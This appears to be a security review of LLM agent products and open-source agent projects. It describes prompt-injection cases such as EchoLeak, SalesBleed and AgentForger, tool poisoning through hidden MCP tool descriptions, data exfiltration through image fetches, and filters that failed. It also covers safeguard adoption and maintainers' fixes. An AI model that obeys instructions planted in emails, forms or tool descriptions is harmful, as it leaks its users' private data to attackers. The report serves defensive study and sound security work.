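| Product and flaw | Untrusted input | What an attacker could reach | Way out for the data | Safeguard that failed or was missing | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, "EchoLeak" (2025) | An email from a stranger | The user's mail and files | An image that the app fetched automatically | Gaps in an injection filter, a link filter and an allowlist | Server-side fix, about four months after the report |
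| Salesforce Agentforce, "SalesBleed" (2026) | A public web form | Customer records | Lookups of internet addresses | A gap in the link filter | Repaired filter on 18 August, after a report in June |
| OpenAI Workspace Agent Builder, "AgentForger" (2026) | Instructions inside a link | Accounts the user had connected, such as mail and Slack | Email sent by a new agent | No confirmation; approvals that a prompt could switch off | Removed the link's parameter within four days |
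| Google Dialogflow CX, "Rogue Agent" (2026) | Code from someone allowed to edit one agent | Conversations of other agents in the same project | An open internet connection | No isolation between agents | Two updates, the last about seven months after the report |
| ChatGPT shared links (2026) | A web page inside a shared chat | The reader's private chats | An image request | A gap in the isolation of the page | Closed the gap |

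The Copilot and Agentforce flaws depend on the model following instructions in text from an untrusted source. The Dialogflow and shared-link flaws are conventional, and AgentForger combines a conventional web flaw with a mistake possible only in an agent builder.

### Text from strangers in Copilot and Agentforce

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using their mail and files. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider sends the employee an email that contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks a question, Copilot may retrieve that email along with internal documents. The model then follows the instructions and puts confidential details in its reply, without the employee having to click on anything.

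Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how each of Microsoft's three safeguards against this failed. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but missed an email that read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but recognised only some ways of writing a link. A browser rule let the app load images only from an allowlist of sites, but the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Without that last gap, the data would have leaked only if the employee clicked a link.

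Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The only known theft was a demonstration by Aim Labs, and Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about LLM security, had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, so the method was not new (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

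The flaw has a CVE, although customers did not have to install a fix. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's record, which GCVE reproduces, labels the flaw CWE-74, a general entry for injection. A search for only CWE-1427, the prompt injection label, would therefore miss the best-known prompt injection flaw of 2025.

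Salesforce's Agentforce agents work with a company's customer records. Many companies put a Salesforce enquiry form on their website, and each submission creates a new record. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that an outsider could write instructions into the form, and an agent that later processed the record would follow them. In a demonstration, Zenity extracted company names and deal sizes. The agent's query tool could typically access accounts and contacts too.

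Salesforce's main defence against data leaks was to filter its agents' replies. Before the software displays a reply, it removes any web address that isn't on a list of trusted ones, according to PromptArmor, another security company. Zenity found a way to get data out that the filter didn't block, and Salesforce repaired the filter.

The same product had a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, a year earlier. That attack also began with the web form, and Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). SalesBleed got past that kind of safeguard. The web form stayed open to attackers both times because a sales agent has to read enquiries from strangers.

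OpenAI has said that some attacks on AI browsers, chiefly prompt injection, are likely to persist (Fortune, 2025). Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email apart from internal documents in the model's input. That could have stopped EchoLeak, but an assistant helping an employee answer a customer may need to read the customer's email and the company's price list together. They note that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts, which lets customers give up some usefulness for more safety.

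Stopping data from leaking is also hard because an agent can have several ways to send it out. In ShadowLeak, a related 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the data was sent from OpenAI's own servers, so a rule in the user's browser would not have stopped it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the leak on its own network.

### A link that built an agent

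OpenAI's Workspace Agent Builder lets employees create an agent by describing what they want. The agent can use accounts they have connected to ChatGPT, such as Outlook or Google Drive, and run on a schedule. Zenity Labs found that the builder took its first instruction from the link that opened it and acted on that instruction as soon as the page loaded. If a logged-in employee with at least one connected account clicked an attacker's link, the builder would create and publish an agent that followed the attacker's instructions.

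Web developers call this mistake cross-site request forgery, in which an outsider gets a logged-in user's browser to make a request the user didn't intend. The normal defence is to require something the outsider can't supply, such as a confirmation from the user. Labelling outside documents as untrusted would probably not have helped much, because the attacker's text reached the builder as though the employee had typed it.

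The other fault is specific to agents. By default, a new agent asked for approval before actions such as sending email. But the builder could turn off approvals on a written request, including the request that created the agent. The agent then ran on the employee's real accounts, even in preview mode.

OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days by removing the part of the link that carried the instruction, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). Zenity reports no change to how the builder handles approval settings. If a prompt can still change them, an attacker who finds another way to get text into the builder could switch approvals off again. OpenAI could prevent this by accepting such changes only from a control that the model can't operate, though setting up an agent would then take a click or two more.

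### Faults in permissions and isolation

Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build chatbots for customer support, financial services and health care. Developers can add their own Python code to these chatbots. Varonis found that Google ran this code for all of a project's chatbots in one shared environment, and that the code could alter system files there. Anyone with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore take control of every other chatbot in the project that used custom code. An attacker could read customers' conversations and send customers messages that appeared to come from the chatbot, such as a request for a password.

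An attacker could do all this without fooling a model, but needed edit permission. That limits the realistic attackers to malicious insiders and people who have taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026), a much smaller group than the people who can send an employee an email. But companies grant narrow permissions to contain such attackers. For example, a contractor who maintains a bank's chatbot for branch opening hours shouldn't be able to read what customers tell its loan chatbot.

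Varonis also found that the shared environment had open internet access, even for customers who had switched on Google's controls for keeping data inside their own part of the cloud. Code running in the environment could obtain an access token for one of Google's low-privilege internal accounts.

Customers could do little about this, because Google managed the environment and its logs didn't record the change to the system files. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before the fix, but it also says such an attack would have been nearly impossible to detect, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none.

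Google's agent services have had other faults of this kind. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes a flaw that could let a developer with rights over one Dialogflow agent gain rights over the whole project. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes a missing permission check that could let some users take over a project by importing a malicious file. It scored 9.4 for severity. Google patched it in March 2026, before either of the Rogue Agent updates, so it is probably separate from that flaw. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that an agent's default identity in Vertex AI, another Google service for building agents, could read all the stored data in the customer's project.

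These cases suggest that Google repeatedly had trouble separating an agent's permissions from those of the project containing it. They don't show that Google is worse at this than its competitors, because competitors might not issue CVEs for flaws in hosted services.

The ChatGPT flaw was in its web interface. ChatGPT can show a small web application inside a chat, isolated so that its code can't touch the rest of the page. Researchers at Parameter Labs found that an on-screen mathematics keyboard on the main page accepted content from these applications without checking it (Willison, 2026, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*). An attacker could steal private data from a signed-in user who opened a malicious shared chat. OpenAI rated the flaw P1, its top priority level (The Hacker News, 2026, *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session*), and paid $5,000, which Willison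 thought was rather low.

OpenAI also used an allowlist to limit which sites the page could load scripts from. This safeguard failed for much the same reason as Microsoft's list in EchoLeak. Both companies had approved a large, reputable service without accounting for what that service would fetch or return at anyone's request.

### What NVIDIA's testers keep finding

NVIDIA's AI Red Team attacks software before release to find weaknesses, so it sees mistakes that would never appear in an advisory. It has assessed dozens of LLM applications, apparently mostly NVIDIA's own. The team lists its three most significant findings but doesn't publish counts, so readers can't tell what share of applications had each one.

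One of the three problems is software that runs model-written code without adequate isolation, which was the most common route in the model-dependent flaws Ma and colleagues studied. NVIDIA's testers see developers start with a modest task, such as drawing a chart, and then extend the same function to calculations or database queries. The testers recommend that the software work out which operation the model's output calls for and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions, with a sandbox for cases that need new code.

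Another is faulty permissions in the document store that a RAG application searches. An application may copy a company's documents using an account that can read everything, and then answer questions from any employee. Someone who can't open the salary spreadsheet can then ask the assistant what is in it. The same thing happens if the original system's permissions were wrong, or if the application is slow to update its permissions after someone loses access. This is a conventional access-control mistake, but a chat assistant makes it worse because employees can learn what a file contains without knowing it exists.

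Too many people can also write to the document store. An assistant that summarises the day's mail has to read mail from strangers. NVIDIA accepts that developers often can't fix this without removing the feature, and suggests letting users choose whether the assistant reads their own documents, those from colleagues, or everything.

The third finding is that some products load images or links from the model's reply, which can send data to an attacker's server. EchoLeak used this method. Researchers have known about the problem since mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team still finds it. The team's preferred remedy is an allowlist of image sources, though EchoLeak shows why developers should also check what each listed source can do.

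### How many serious findings do clients fix?

A penetration test is a commissioned audit in which specialists attack the system. Cobalt, which sells these tests and advises its customers to test more, publishes the broadest statistics on LLM applications. An outside firm, the Cyentia Institute, analysed the data, which cover more than 2,700 organisations (Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). Cobalt's customers are companies that already pay for testing.

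Cobalt reported in *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) that clients had fixed 38.4% of the high-risk findings in AI and LLM applications, up from 21% a year earlier (*Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*). This was the lowest rate for any type of system, compared with 77.3% for programming interfaces (APIs). Cobalt says that two serious AI flaws stay open for every one that a client fixes, but at a fix rate of 38.4% the number is about 1.6.

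Cobalt doesn't say how many of the findings came from LLM tests. Its percentages would all fit a total of 402, with 151 cases of prompt injection and two findings in the rarest category, but larger totals would fit too. If the true number is near 400, about 130 findings were high-risk and clients had fixed about 50 of them. The margin of error on that fix rate would be roughly eight percentage points, far less than the gap between LLM applications and APIs. A few clients with many open findings could still distort the rate. That may be happening in Cobalt's wider data, where the typical organisation fixes 86% of its serious findings but the overall rate is only 52%.

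Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low rate largely to problems inside the models, which clients often can't fix themselves. This explanation is partly convincing. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the findings, and a client may have no way to resolve a finding that the model follows injected instructions. But the client can still limit the damage by removing a tool or a permission, and insecure output handling (10.2%) and excessive agency (4%) are mostly in the client's own software. Separate fix rates for each type would show whether clients are unable to fix the problems or just slow to do so.

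The median time to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt considers this good news because it thinks clients used to fix only the easy problems and now attempt harder ones. The rise in the fix rate supports that explanation, but clients could also have become slower at the same kind of work.

Cobalt's best-known figure, a "2.7x risk multiplier", compares the share of findings that were high-risk in AI applications (32%) with the share overall (12%). It doesn't measure how dangerous a product is. If three of the ten flaws testers find in a chatbot are serious, and six of the 50 they find in an online shop are, the chatbot has the higher share but the shop has twice as many serious flaws.

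Cobalt also commissioned a survey of about 450 security professionals, and 19% reported an LLM security incident at their organisation in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Cobalt attributes 44% of the incidents to employees using AI tools without approval, for example by pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot. Flaws in integrations might have caused the remaining incidents, which roughly one in ten respondents reported.

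The survey also gives a reason to doubt what managers say about fixes. Among senior executives, 57% believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the people who do the work agreed.

### Do well-resourced vendors make the same mistakes?

Reports and audits of commercial products have found the same kinds of mistake that are common in open-source advisories. Microsoft and Salesforce displayed model output that could leak data, OpenAI failed to keep untrusted page content isolated, and Google left out permission checks. NVIDIA's testers find unsafe handling of generated code inside the company, even though it has its own AI security team.

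The commercial products tended to have more safeguards. In LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature, nothing checked the model's query before the database ran it, whereas an attack on Copilot had to get past three separate defences. OpenAI's agents asked for approval by default. Some of this contrast may come from selection, since a security company gets a better story from defeating several safeguards than from finding none. In Dialogflow, however, Varonis found no restrictions on what a developer's code could do.

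The vendors took between four days and about seven months to fix these flaws for all their customers. These times aren't a fair measure of diligence, because OpenAI could fix its flaw by deleting one parameter, while Google probably had to change how it ran its customers' code.

None of this evidence can show whether large vendors make such mistakes less often. To find out, the same testers would have to examine a random selection of commercial and open-source products with equal access to both. Even a lower rate might not mean less harm, because one flaw in Copilot can expose the mail and files of thousands of companies. Those companies' security teams can't inspect or repair the code, so they depend on the vendor to do it.

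## Which recommended safeguards do agent projects contain?

Most popular open-source agent projects contain some of the safeguards that security agencies recommend, but few include tests for prompt injection. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found approval or authorisation controls in about nine in ten. Sandboxes, permission rules and protection for secrets such as passwords and access keys were each present in about two-thirds. Only eight projects had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The review covers what is in a project's files, so a safeguard can count even if it is turned off, faulty or easy to bypass.

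### What the guidance recommends

The fullest official list of recommended safeguards is in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with Britain's NCSC, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and others. The NCSC added interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents of AI agents acting without authorisation. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes that advice in detail. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) summarises OWASP's 2025 list, which makes similar recommendations.

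The Australian guidance covers all seven safeguards in the table.

| Safeguard | What a developer or deployer should do | Also recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give the agent only the permissions its task requires | OWASP's 2025 list; NCSC's August advice |
| Approval of risky actions | Have a person confirm actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting records | OWASP's 2025 list; NCSC's August advice |
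| Isolation | Run the agent in a sandbox and limit its network access | NCSC's August advice |
| Output checks | Check the model's output and tool results before relying on them | OWASP's 2025 list |
| Secret handling | Use short-lived credentials and expose them to the agent as little as possible | NCSC's August advice |
| Logging | Record what the agent does, in logs that it can't alter | NCSC's August advice |
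| Adversarial testing | Attack the system to find weaknesses | OWASP's 2025 list |

OWASP's separate list for agents adds a principle of "least agency". According to *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, an article by the security vendor Aikido, this means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. A mail assistant might need permission to send messages but still let the user decide when to send one.

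The NCSC also passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't search the inbox or forward anything, which would stop the attack in OWASP's mail example. But it also couldn't look up an earlier message to help the user reply.

The advice on filters is less consistent. The Australian guidance includes prompt injection filters as one of several layers of defence. In December 2025, the NCSC had warned developers to be wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. The NCSC prefers safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. Developers can follow both pieces of advice by using a filter to block some attacks and assuming that others will get through.

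The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. OpenAI's agent builder broke this rule by letting a written request turn approvals off. The NCSC suggests monitoring logs for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to make an injection work. It also wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model.

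Among model providers, Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* makes a similar case for tight permissions. An agent can work as designed and still do things a person wouldn't approve if its boundaries are unclear, its permissions are too broad or nobody closely controls its tool use. Some of the remedies Microsoft describes are features of its own products.

The US standards agency, NIST, has published less material that downstream developers can use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to write security controls for several kinds of AI, including agents. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since an executive order in September 2026.) In October, the only draft on the project's page was an outline for predictive AI. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents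 and ways to mitigate them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. It covers technical controls, monitoring and shutdown, but it defines an incident as an agent taking actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, which excludes prompt injection.

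### How common each safeguard is

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues searched GitHub for agent projects with at least 100 stars. They kept those in which a model could take actions such as editing files, running commands or controlling a browser. Nearly half (72 of 157) are coding assistants or other agents for software development. Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and had to cite a specific file for every safeguard they recorded.

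Dai and colleagues don't give separate figures for logging or output checks. The logging figure in the next table comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested seven development tools in November 2025.

| Safeguard | Adoption | Source | What the figure leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation | 143 of 156 projects (91.7%) | Dai and colleagues | How many ask a person before a risky action |
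| Sandbox or other isolation | 107 of 153 (69.9%) | Dai and colleagues | Whether it is on, and which tools it covers |
| Permission rules | 102 of 156 (65.4%) | Dai and colleagues | How narrow the permissions are in practice |
| Secret handling | 99 of 155 (63.9%) | Dai and colleagues | Whether secrets can still leak another way |
| Limits on what a browser agent can visit or use | 87 of 119 (73.1%) | Dai and colleagues | Whether deployers set any limits |
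| Security tests | 95 of 157 (60.5%) | Dai and colleagues | How many of the agent's actions they cover |
| Prompt injection or other adversarial tests | 8 of 157 (5.1%) | Dai and colleagues | How many developers test privately |
| Logging | Full in 1 of 7 tools, partial in 2 | Huang and colleagues | Whether two of the other tools keep logs |
| Output checks | No figure | None | How common they are |

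### What the percentages count

Except in the two rows on tests, Dai and colleagues' percentages are shares of the projects that face the relevant risk. For example, the 73.1% for browser limits excludes 38 projects whose agents don't use a browser. Using all 157 projects instead would barely change the figures for the other safeguards, because nearly all the projects can reach a network, handle credentials and open files. Approval would still be about 91% and secret handling about 63%.

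The approval figure combines two different controls, which makes it the easiest to misread. Dai and colleagues' examples include Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which asks the user to confirm actions. They also include Cherry Studio, a chat application, which requires programs that call its sensitive functions to present a key. The key blocks programs that don't have it, but it doesn't stop the application's own agent from deleting a file after reading a malicious web page. The share of projects in which a person approves risky actions is therefore at most about nine in ten, and probably lower.

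Of the 148 projects whose agents can run commands on the host computer, 45 had no sandbox and 11 had no approval or authorisation control. The NCSC advises that agents should always run in a sandbox. Some deployers may add their own, for instance by running the whole project in a container, but a project's files can't show how many do.

The reviewers used automated searches and language-model summaries to find relevant files, then checked them by hand, but they could have missed safeguards that had unusual names or were part of a hosted service. They settled unclear cases by discussion and didn't measure how often they agreed before discussing them, so readers can't judge how consistently they applied the labels. Differences of a few percentage points between safeguards therefore mean little. The gap between 60.5% for security tests and 5.1% for adversarial tests is too large for such errors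 to explain easily.

### A check on one route but not another

An agent can often do the same thing in several ways. It might delete a file with a file-editing tool, a shell command or a tool on an MCP server. If only the file-editing tool requires approval, a misled model can still delete the file with a shell command.

Dai and colleagues' main finding is that projects often apply controls unevenly across such routes. One example is Gemini CLI, which can act through a shell, the file system, a browser, web requests and MCP servers. It shows how many routes developers have to control consistently, though Dai and colleagues don't identify one in Gemini CLI that lacks a control.

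Dai and colleagues describe a more definite gap in HexStrike AI. One of the project's network interfaces lets callers run commands on the host computer without logging in, and the reviewers found no sandbox to contain those commands. Dai and colleagues treat such cases as candidates for closer review, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

The study gives a figure of 152 projects (96.8%) for "inconsistent control across overlapping action paths". This is the number of projects with several routes to similar powers, where such inconsistency could arise. The study doesn't count the projects in which one route has a control that an equivalent route lacks.

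In 123 projects (78.3%), the reviewers saw a possible way to reach a sensitive action outside the interactive mode in which the software checks it. This could be an automatic mode, a setup script or a network interface. A sandbox would help in these projects if it confined commands from every mode, but 39 of the 123 had no sandbox.

The finding is plausible because published flaws follow the same pattern. For example, LangChain's sitemap loader checked pages but not further sitemaps. Uneven coverage would help explain why Shen and colleagues found so many flaws caused by missing checks on tools, even though most projects contain controls somewhere.

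Dai and colleagues recommend organising controls around the resource they protect. A rule about a private file would then apply whether the agent reached it through a file tool, the shell or a browser upload. Developers can do this fairly easily for their own tools by sending every request through one shared check. A third-party MCP server runs its own code and may bypass that check, so it would also need isolation.

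### Few tests include an attacker

Of the 157 projects, 137 (87.3%) contain ordinary software tests. Security tests check that an agent can't cross a boundary. For example, Browser Use, an agent that controls a web browser, has tests that confirm that forbidden sites stay blocked and that the software removes password fields from its copy of a page.

Browser Use has no adversarial tests that meet Dai and colleagues' definition. Tests that do meet it might not attack a model. The ones in oh-my-claudecode, for example, check that fixed instructions come first in each prompt and that the software rejects malformed file paths.

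A boundary test is useful whatever causes the model to misbehave, so the 5.1% figure is less alarming than it looks. Software that blocks a forbidden site does so whether the model's request came from an injection or a mistake. The NCSC also prefers this kind of safeguard.

But boundary tests miss attacks that use only permitted actions, such as forwarding private messages in OWASP's mail example. Developers have to run the whole agent on hostile text to find out how often such attacks could succeed. These tests cost money and can give a different result each time, which may be why developers seldom include them. Some developers may also rely on the model provider's tests.

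Dai and colleagues suggest a less resource-intensive test that replays a recording of the agent attempting a forbidden action. The test should fail if someone has removed the approval step or the sandbox. It would catch a safeguard that stopped working after an update, but it wouldn't show how often a model can be manipulated.

The paper also reports that 97.8% of affected projects lack adversarial tests. The affected projects appear to be the 45 in which reviewers saw a path from untrusted text to a later action. That count seems too low, because 119 projects have agents that use a browser, and most of those agents can probably read a stranger's web page and then call a tool. The 5.1% figure is safer because it covers all 157 projects.

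### How seven development tools handled malicious tools

Huang and colleagues compared how products behave when a tool is malicious. They connected each product to an MCP server with hidden instructions in its tool descriptions, a method called tool poisoning, and then made ordinary requests. Each of the four attacks used instructions for the model to read private files, record the user's activity with other tools, display a link with a disguised destination, or download and run a script.

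The table combines the results with the researchers' ratings of what each product showed its users.

| Product | Attacks stopped | Partly stopped | Succeeded | Shows a tool's arguments | Warns of risks | Keeps logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
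| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 | Fully | Yes | Yes |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 | Poorly | Partly | No |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 | Poorly | No | No |

Huang and colleagues consider Claude Desktop and Cline the most secure. The attack results alone don't support that ranking for Cline. It ran the downloaded script, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Continue each stopped three attacks and partly stopped the fourth. However, Cline was the only product that clearly displayed all of a tool's arguments, and it explicitly warned the user about the attempt to read private files.

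Cursor's result in the file-reading test shows how an approval step can fail. The malicious tool claimed to add two numbers, and the user saw only a request to do that. The model had also read private files, and once the user approved the request, Cursor let it pass their contents to the tool in an argument the user couldn't see. A project with the same approval step would count towards Dai and colleagues' nine in ten.

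Much of the protection in the other products came from the model. Continue had no injection detection of its own, but it blocked the file-reading attack because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry it out. Cursor used several models under its default setting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the product from that of the model. Someone who switches Continue to a model that refuses less often could lose this protection without changing any security setting. In August, the NCSC warned against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

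Of the seven products, Gemini CLI and Cline partially checked tool descriptions before accepting them, and the other five did not check them at all. A check at installation would miss any later changes to the descriptions.

The researchers assessed sandboxing from documentation and other public descriptions, without testing it. They concluded that Cline, Continue and Langflow had none, and that Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI possibly had some. They couldn't tell for Claude Desktop. The tests used versions from November 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold.

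### Safeguards that depend on a setting

Many safeguards are optional, so their effect depends on the default and on whether users change it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the approval and sandbox modes determine what a shell command can do. Cline and Continue let users choose which actions the software approves automatically.

Huang and colleagues report that Cursor, by default, asked users to confirm terminal commands but gave tools access to the whole file system. Langflow, the only agent framework in their comparison, left more of the security work to developers. They could add a component that filters text before it reaches the model, but the framework often didn't enforce separation between trusted instructions and outside text.

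Browser Use also shows that a safeguard in the code can do little for developers who keep the default settings. Developers can restrict which sites its agent visits, and the project tests that the restriction works. But Dai and colleagues' reviewers flagged its default site policy as part of a prompt injection risk.

Asking for approval by default also has a weakness, because people who face many requests start approving them without reading, sometimes in batches, as Huang and colleagues point out. They advise users of Cursor, Cline and Gemini CLI never to let the agent run terminal commands automatically, but following that advice leads to more requests and probably more careless approvals. A sandbox doesn't depend on the user's attention. It can allow routine work inside a project folder without approval, so the software only has to ask about actions that reach outside the folder.

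Better defaults have helped with a similar problem, SQL injection. According to the NCSC, these attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches then led to better defaults and methods that made the flaw rare in websites. Parameterised queries barely inconvenience a website's users, but an agent's safeguards often stop users from doing something they want, such as leaving the agent to work unattended. More users therefore have a reason to turn the safeguards off.

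## How do maintainers respond to reports, and do their fixes hold?

Maintainers of agent applications respond to most reports within two months, but they fully fix fewer than half of the reported flaws. Of the 221 flaws in Shen and colleagues' sample, maintainers acted on 133 (60.2%) within 60 days and another 26 after that. They had not acted on the other 62 (28.1%) by the time of the study.

When maintainers acted, they took a median of 11 days and a mean of 30.3. A quarter of the responses took two days or less, a quarter took 50 days or more, and the slowest took 209. The median excludes the 62 flaws that nobody addressed. If those were counted as still open, the median for the whole sample would be between 11 and 50 days.

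These times measure how soon a maintainer responded, which wasn't always with a fix, since Shen and colleagues count a warning in the documentation as a response. They chose the 60-day cut-off themselves because there is no agreed deadline for flaws of this kind.

Maintainers ignored or disputed 52 of the 62 unaddressed reports. The study counts these two reactions together, so the number of reports ignored is unknown. Maintainers replied to the other ten but changed nothing. Most of those ten involved software that passes a model's output to a tool without checking it.

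### What maintainers change

Shen and colleagues sorted the responses to the other 159 flaws into six types. The counts add up to more than 159 because maintainers sometimes responded to one flaw in several ways.

| Response | Flaws | What the maintainer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 93 | Adds rules that filter out dangerous text | An attacker may find something the rules miss |
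| Safer implementation | 34 | Rewrites the feature | The new design may have its own flaws |
| Security notice | 25 | Warns users in the code, the documentation or the running program | The flaw remains |
| Removal | 13 | Deletes the feature | Users lose it, or stay on an old version |
| Move to an experimental package | 12 | Puts the code in a separate package and disclaims responsibility for its security | The flaw remains for anyone who installs that package |
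| Isolation | 2 | Runs the feature in a container or similar environment | An attacker can still damage whatever the container can reach |

Sanitisation is popular because a developer can add a few checks without redesigning anything. A safer implementation takes more work but can remove the danger altogether. In the discussions that Nguyen and colleagues studied, for example, developers recommended replacing pickle, a Python format that allows unsafe deserialisation, with safetensors, which stores only a model's data.

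Maintainers rarely respond to a particular flaw by adding isolation, although Dai and colleagues found some form of it in about 70% of agent projects in 2026. Both can be true because a project may have had a sandbox before anyone reported a flaw, or have added one since. Nguyen and colleagues also found that developers discussed sandboxing but seldom adopted it, because it was complex to set up.

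### How many fixes hold

Shen and colleagues judged whether an attacker could still exploit each flaw after the maintainer responded. The flaw was no longer exploitable in 104 cases and still exploitable in 43. The remaining 12 were safe only if the user configured the software correctly. The success rate depends on whether those 12 count as successes and whether the total includes unaddressed flaws.

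| What counts as success | Of the 159 attempted fixes | Of all 221 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw closed, or closed if configured correctly | 116 (73.0%) | 116 (52.5%) |
| Flaw closed for everyone | 104 (65.4%) | 104 (47.1%) |

Shen and colleagues use the 73.0% figure, which is the right one for a careful deployer who reads the instructions and wants to know whether a fix can work. The 65.4% figure is better for estimating how much danger remains across all installations, because some deployers will get the configuration wrong. The broader 47.1% figure measures how often a reported flaw is closed without further effort from users.

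In 17 of the 43 failures, the maintainers only added a notice or moved the code to an experimental package. Calling these failed fixes is a little harsh, since a maintainer who writes a warning may not have meant to fix the flaw. Excluding them lowers the failure rate from 27% to 18% (26 of 142).

Another 24 failures came from filters with incomplete rules. That is about a quarter of the 93 flaws for which maintainers used sanitisation, so filters worked more often than they failed.

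Of the 43 flaws whose fixes failed, 24 involved software passing a model's output to a tool without checking it. The sample contains 52 flaws of this kind, so fixes failed for 46% of them, compared with 11% of the other 169. These percentages count only failed fixes, so they understate how many flaws remained open, since maintainers never tried to fix some of them.

### PALChain

LangChain's PALChain component answers arithmetic and logic problems by having a model write Python code and then running it. At first it didn't check the code, so an attacker who could influence the model could run commands on the server. GitHub added the flaw to its advisory database in July 2023.

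LangChain responded by moving PALChain out of its main package. In *remove CVEs (#8092)*, co-founder Harrison Chase (2023) copied PALChain and other code with known vulnerabilities into an experimental section on 21 July, with "Zero changes to functionality". Ten days later, LangChain (2023) announced a separate package, langchain_experimental, and said it now contained every component that had led to a CVE. Version 0.0.247 of the main package no longer included PALChain, according to Safety's vulnerability database.

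Shen and colleagues describe the move as a compromise reached after LangChain's patches had failed. But according to Safety's record, LangChain attempted the repairs after the move, inside the experimental package. It added a filter that inspected code the model wrote and rejected certain imports and functions. In October, GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reported that attackers could get past the filter. LangChain extended the list of rejected imports and functions, and four months later GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) reported that attackers could get past the new version too.

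LangChain extended the list once more, but by then its developers had stopped expecting the approach to work. One of them retitled a proposed patch because they didn't think they could claim it prevented attackers from running code, and added that a filter that blocks named elements, rather than allowing only named ones, is "impossible to guarantee". Safety lists another CVE, CVE-2024-38459, after that patch.

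LangChain eventually required developers to switch on a setting before PALChain would run. LangChain's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* explains that the filter won't stop sophisticated attackers and can't replace a proper sandbox.

The move helped people who used LangChain for other things, because the package they installed no longer contained the dangerous code, but it didn't help people who installed the new package because they needed PALChain. LangChain also expected the separation to let it accept experimental features faster, so the move may have made it easier to publish other risky code.

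### Why blocklists fail for general-purpose code

A blocklist works only if it includes everything dangerous. Python, like other general-purpose languages, gives programmers many ways to do the same thing, and new versions and libraries add more. An attacker can get past the blocklist with any one of these that the maintainer didn't foresee.

The filter also checks code before it runs, but what the code does may depend on values that exist only at runtime. No program can determine in advance what every other program will do, so a filter that blocks all harmful code must also block some harmless code.

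An allowlist would reject some legitimate requests. For a calculator it would reject few, because numbers, arithmetic operators and a few functions cover most of what users ask for. PALChain is closer to a calculator than to a general programming tool, so an allowlist might have been practical there. Shen and colleagues object that allowlists work against the open-ended design that makes agents attractive, but this objection is stronger for an agent that writes and tests whole programs.

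A sandbox is expensive for services with many users, but it doesn't depend on anyone judging the code or listing every possible attack.

### When a bad fix leads to another CVE

Incomplete fixes are also a problem outside agent applications. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the 529 flaws they studied (56.7%). They judged 24 of the 300 fixes (8%) ineffective, and these led to 34 further flaws.

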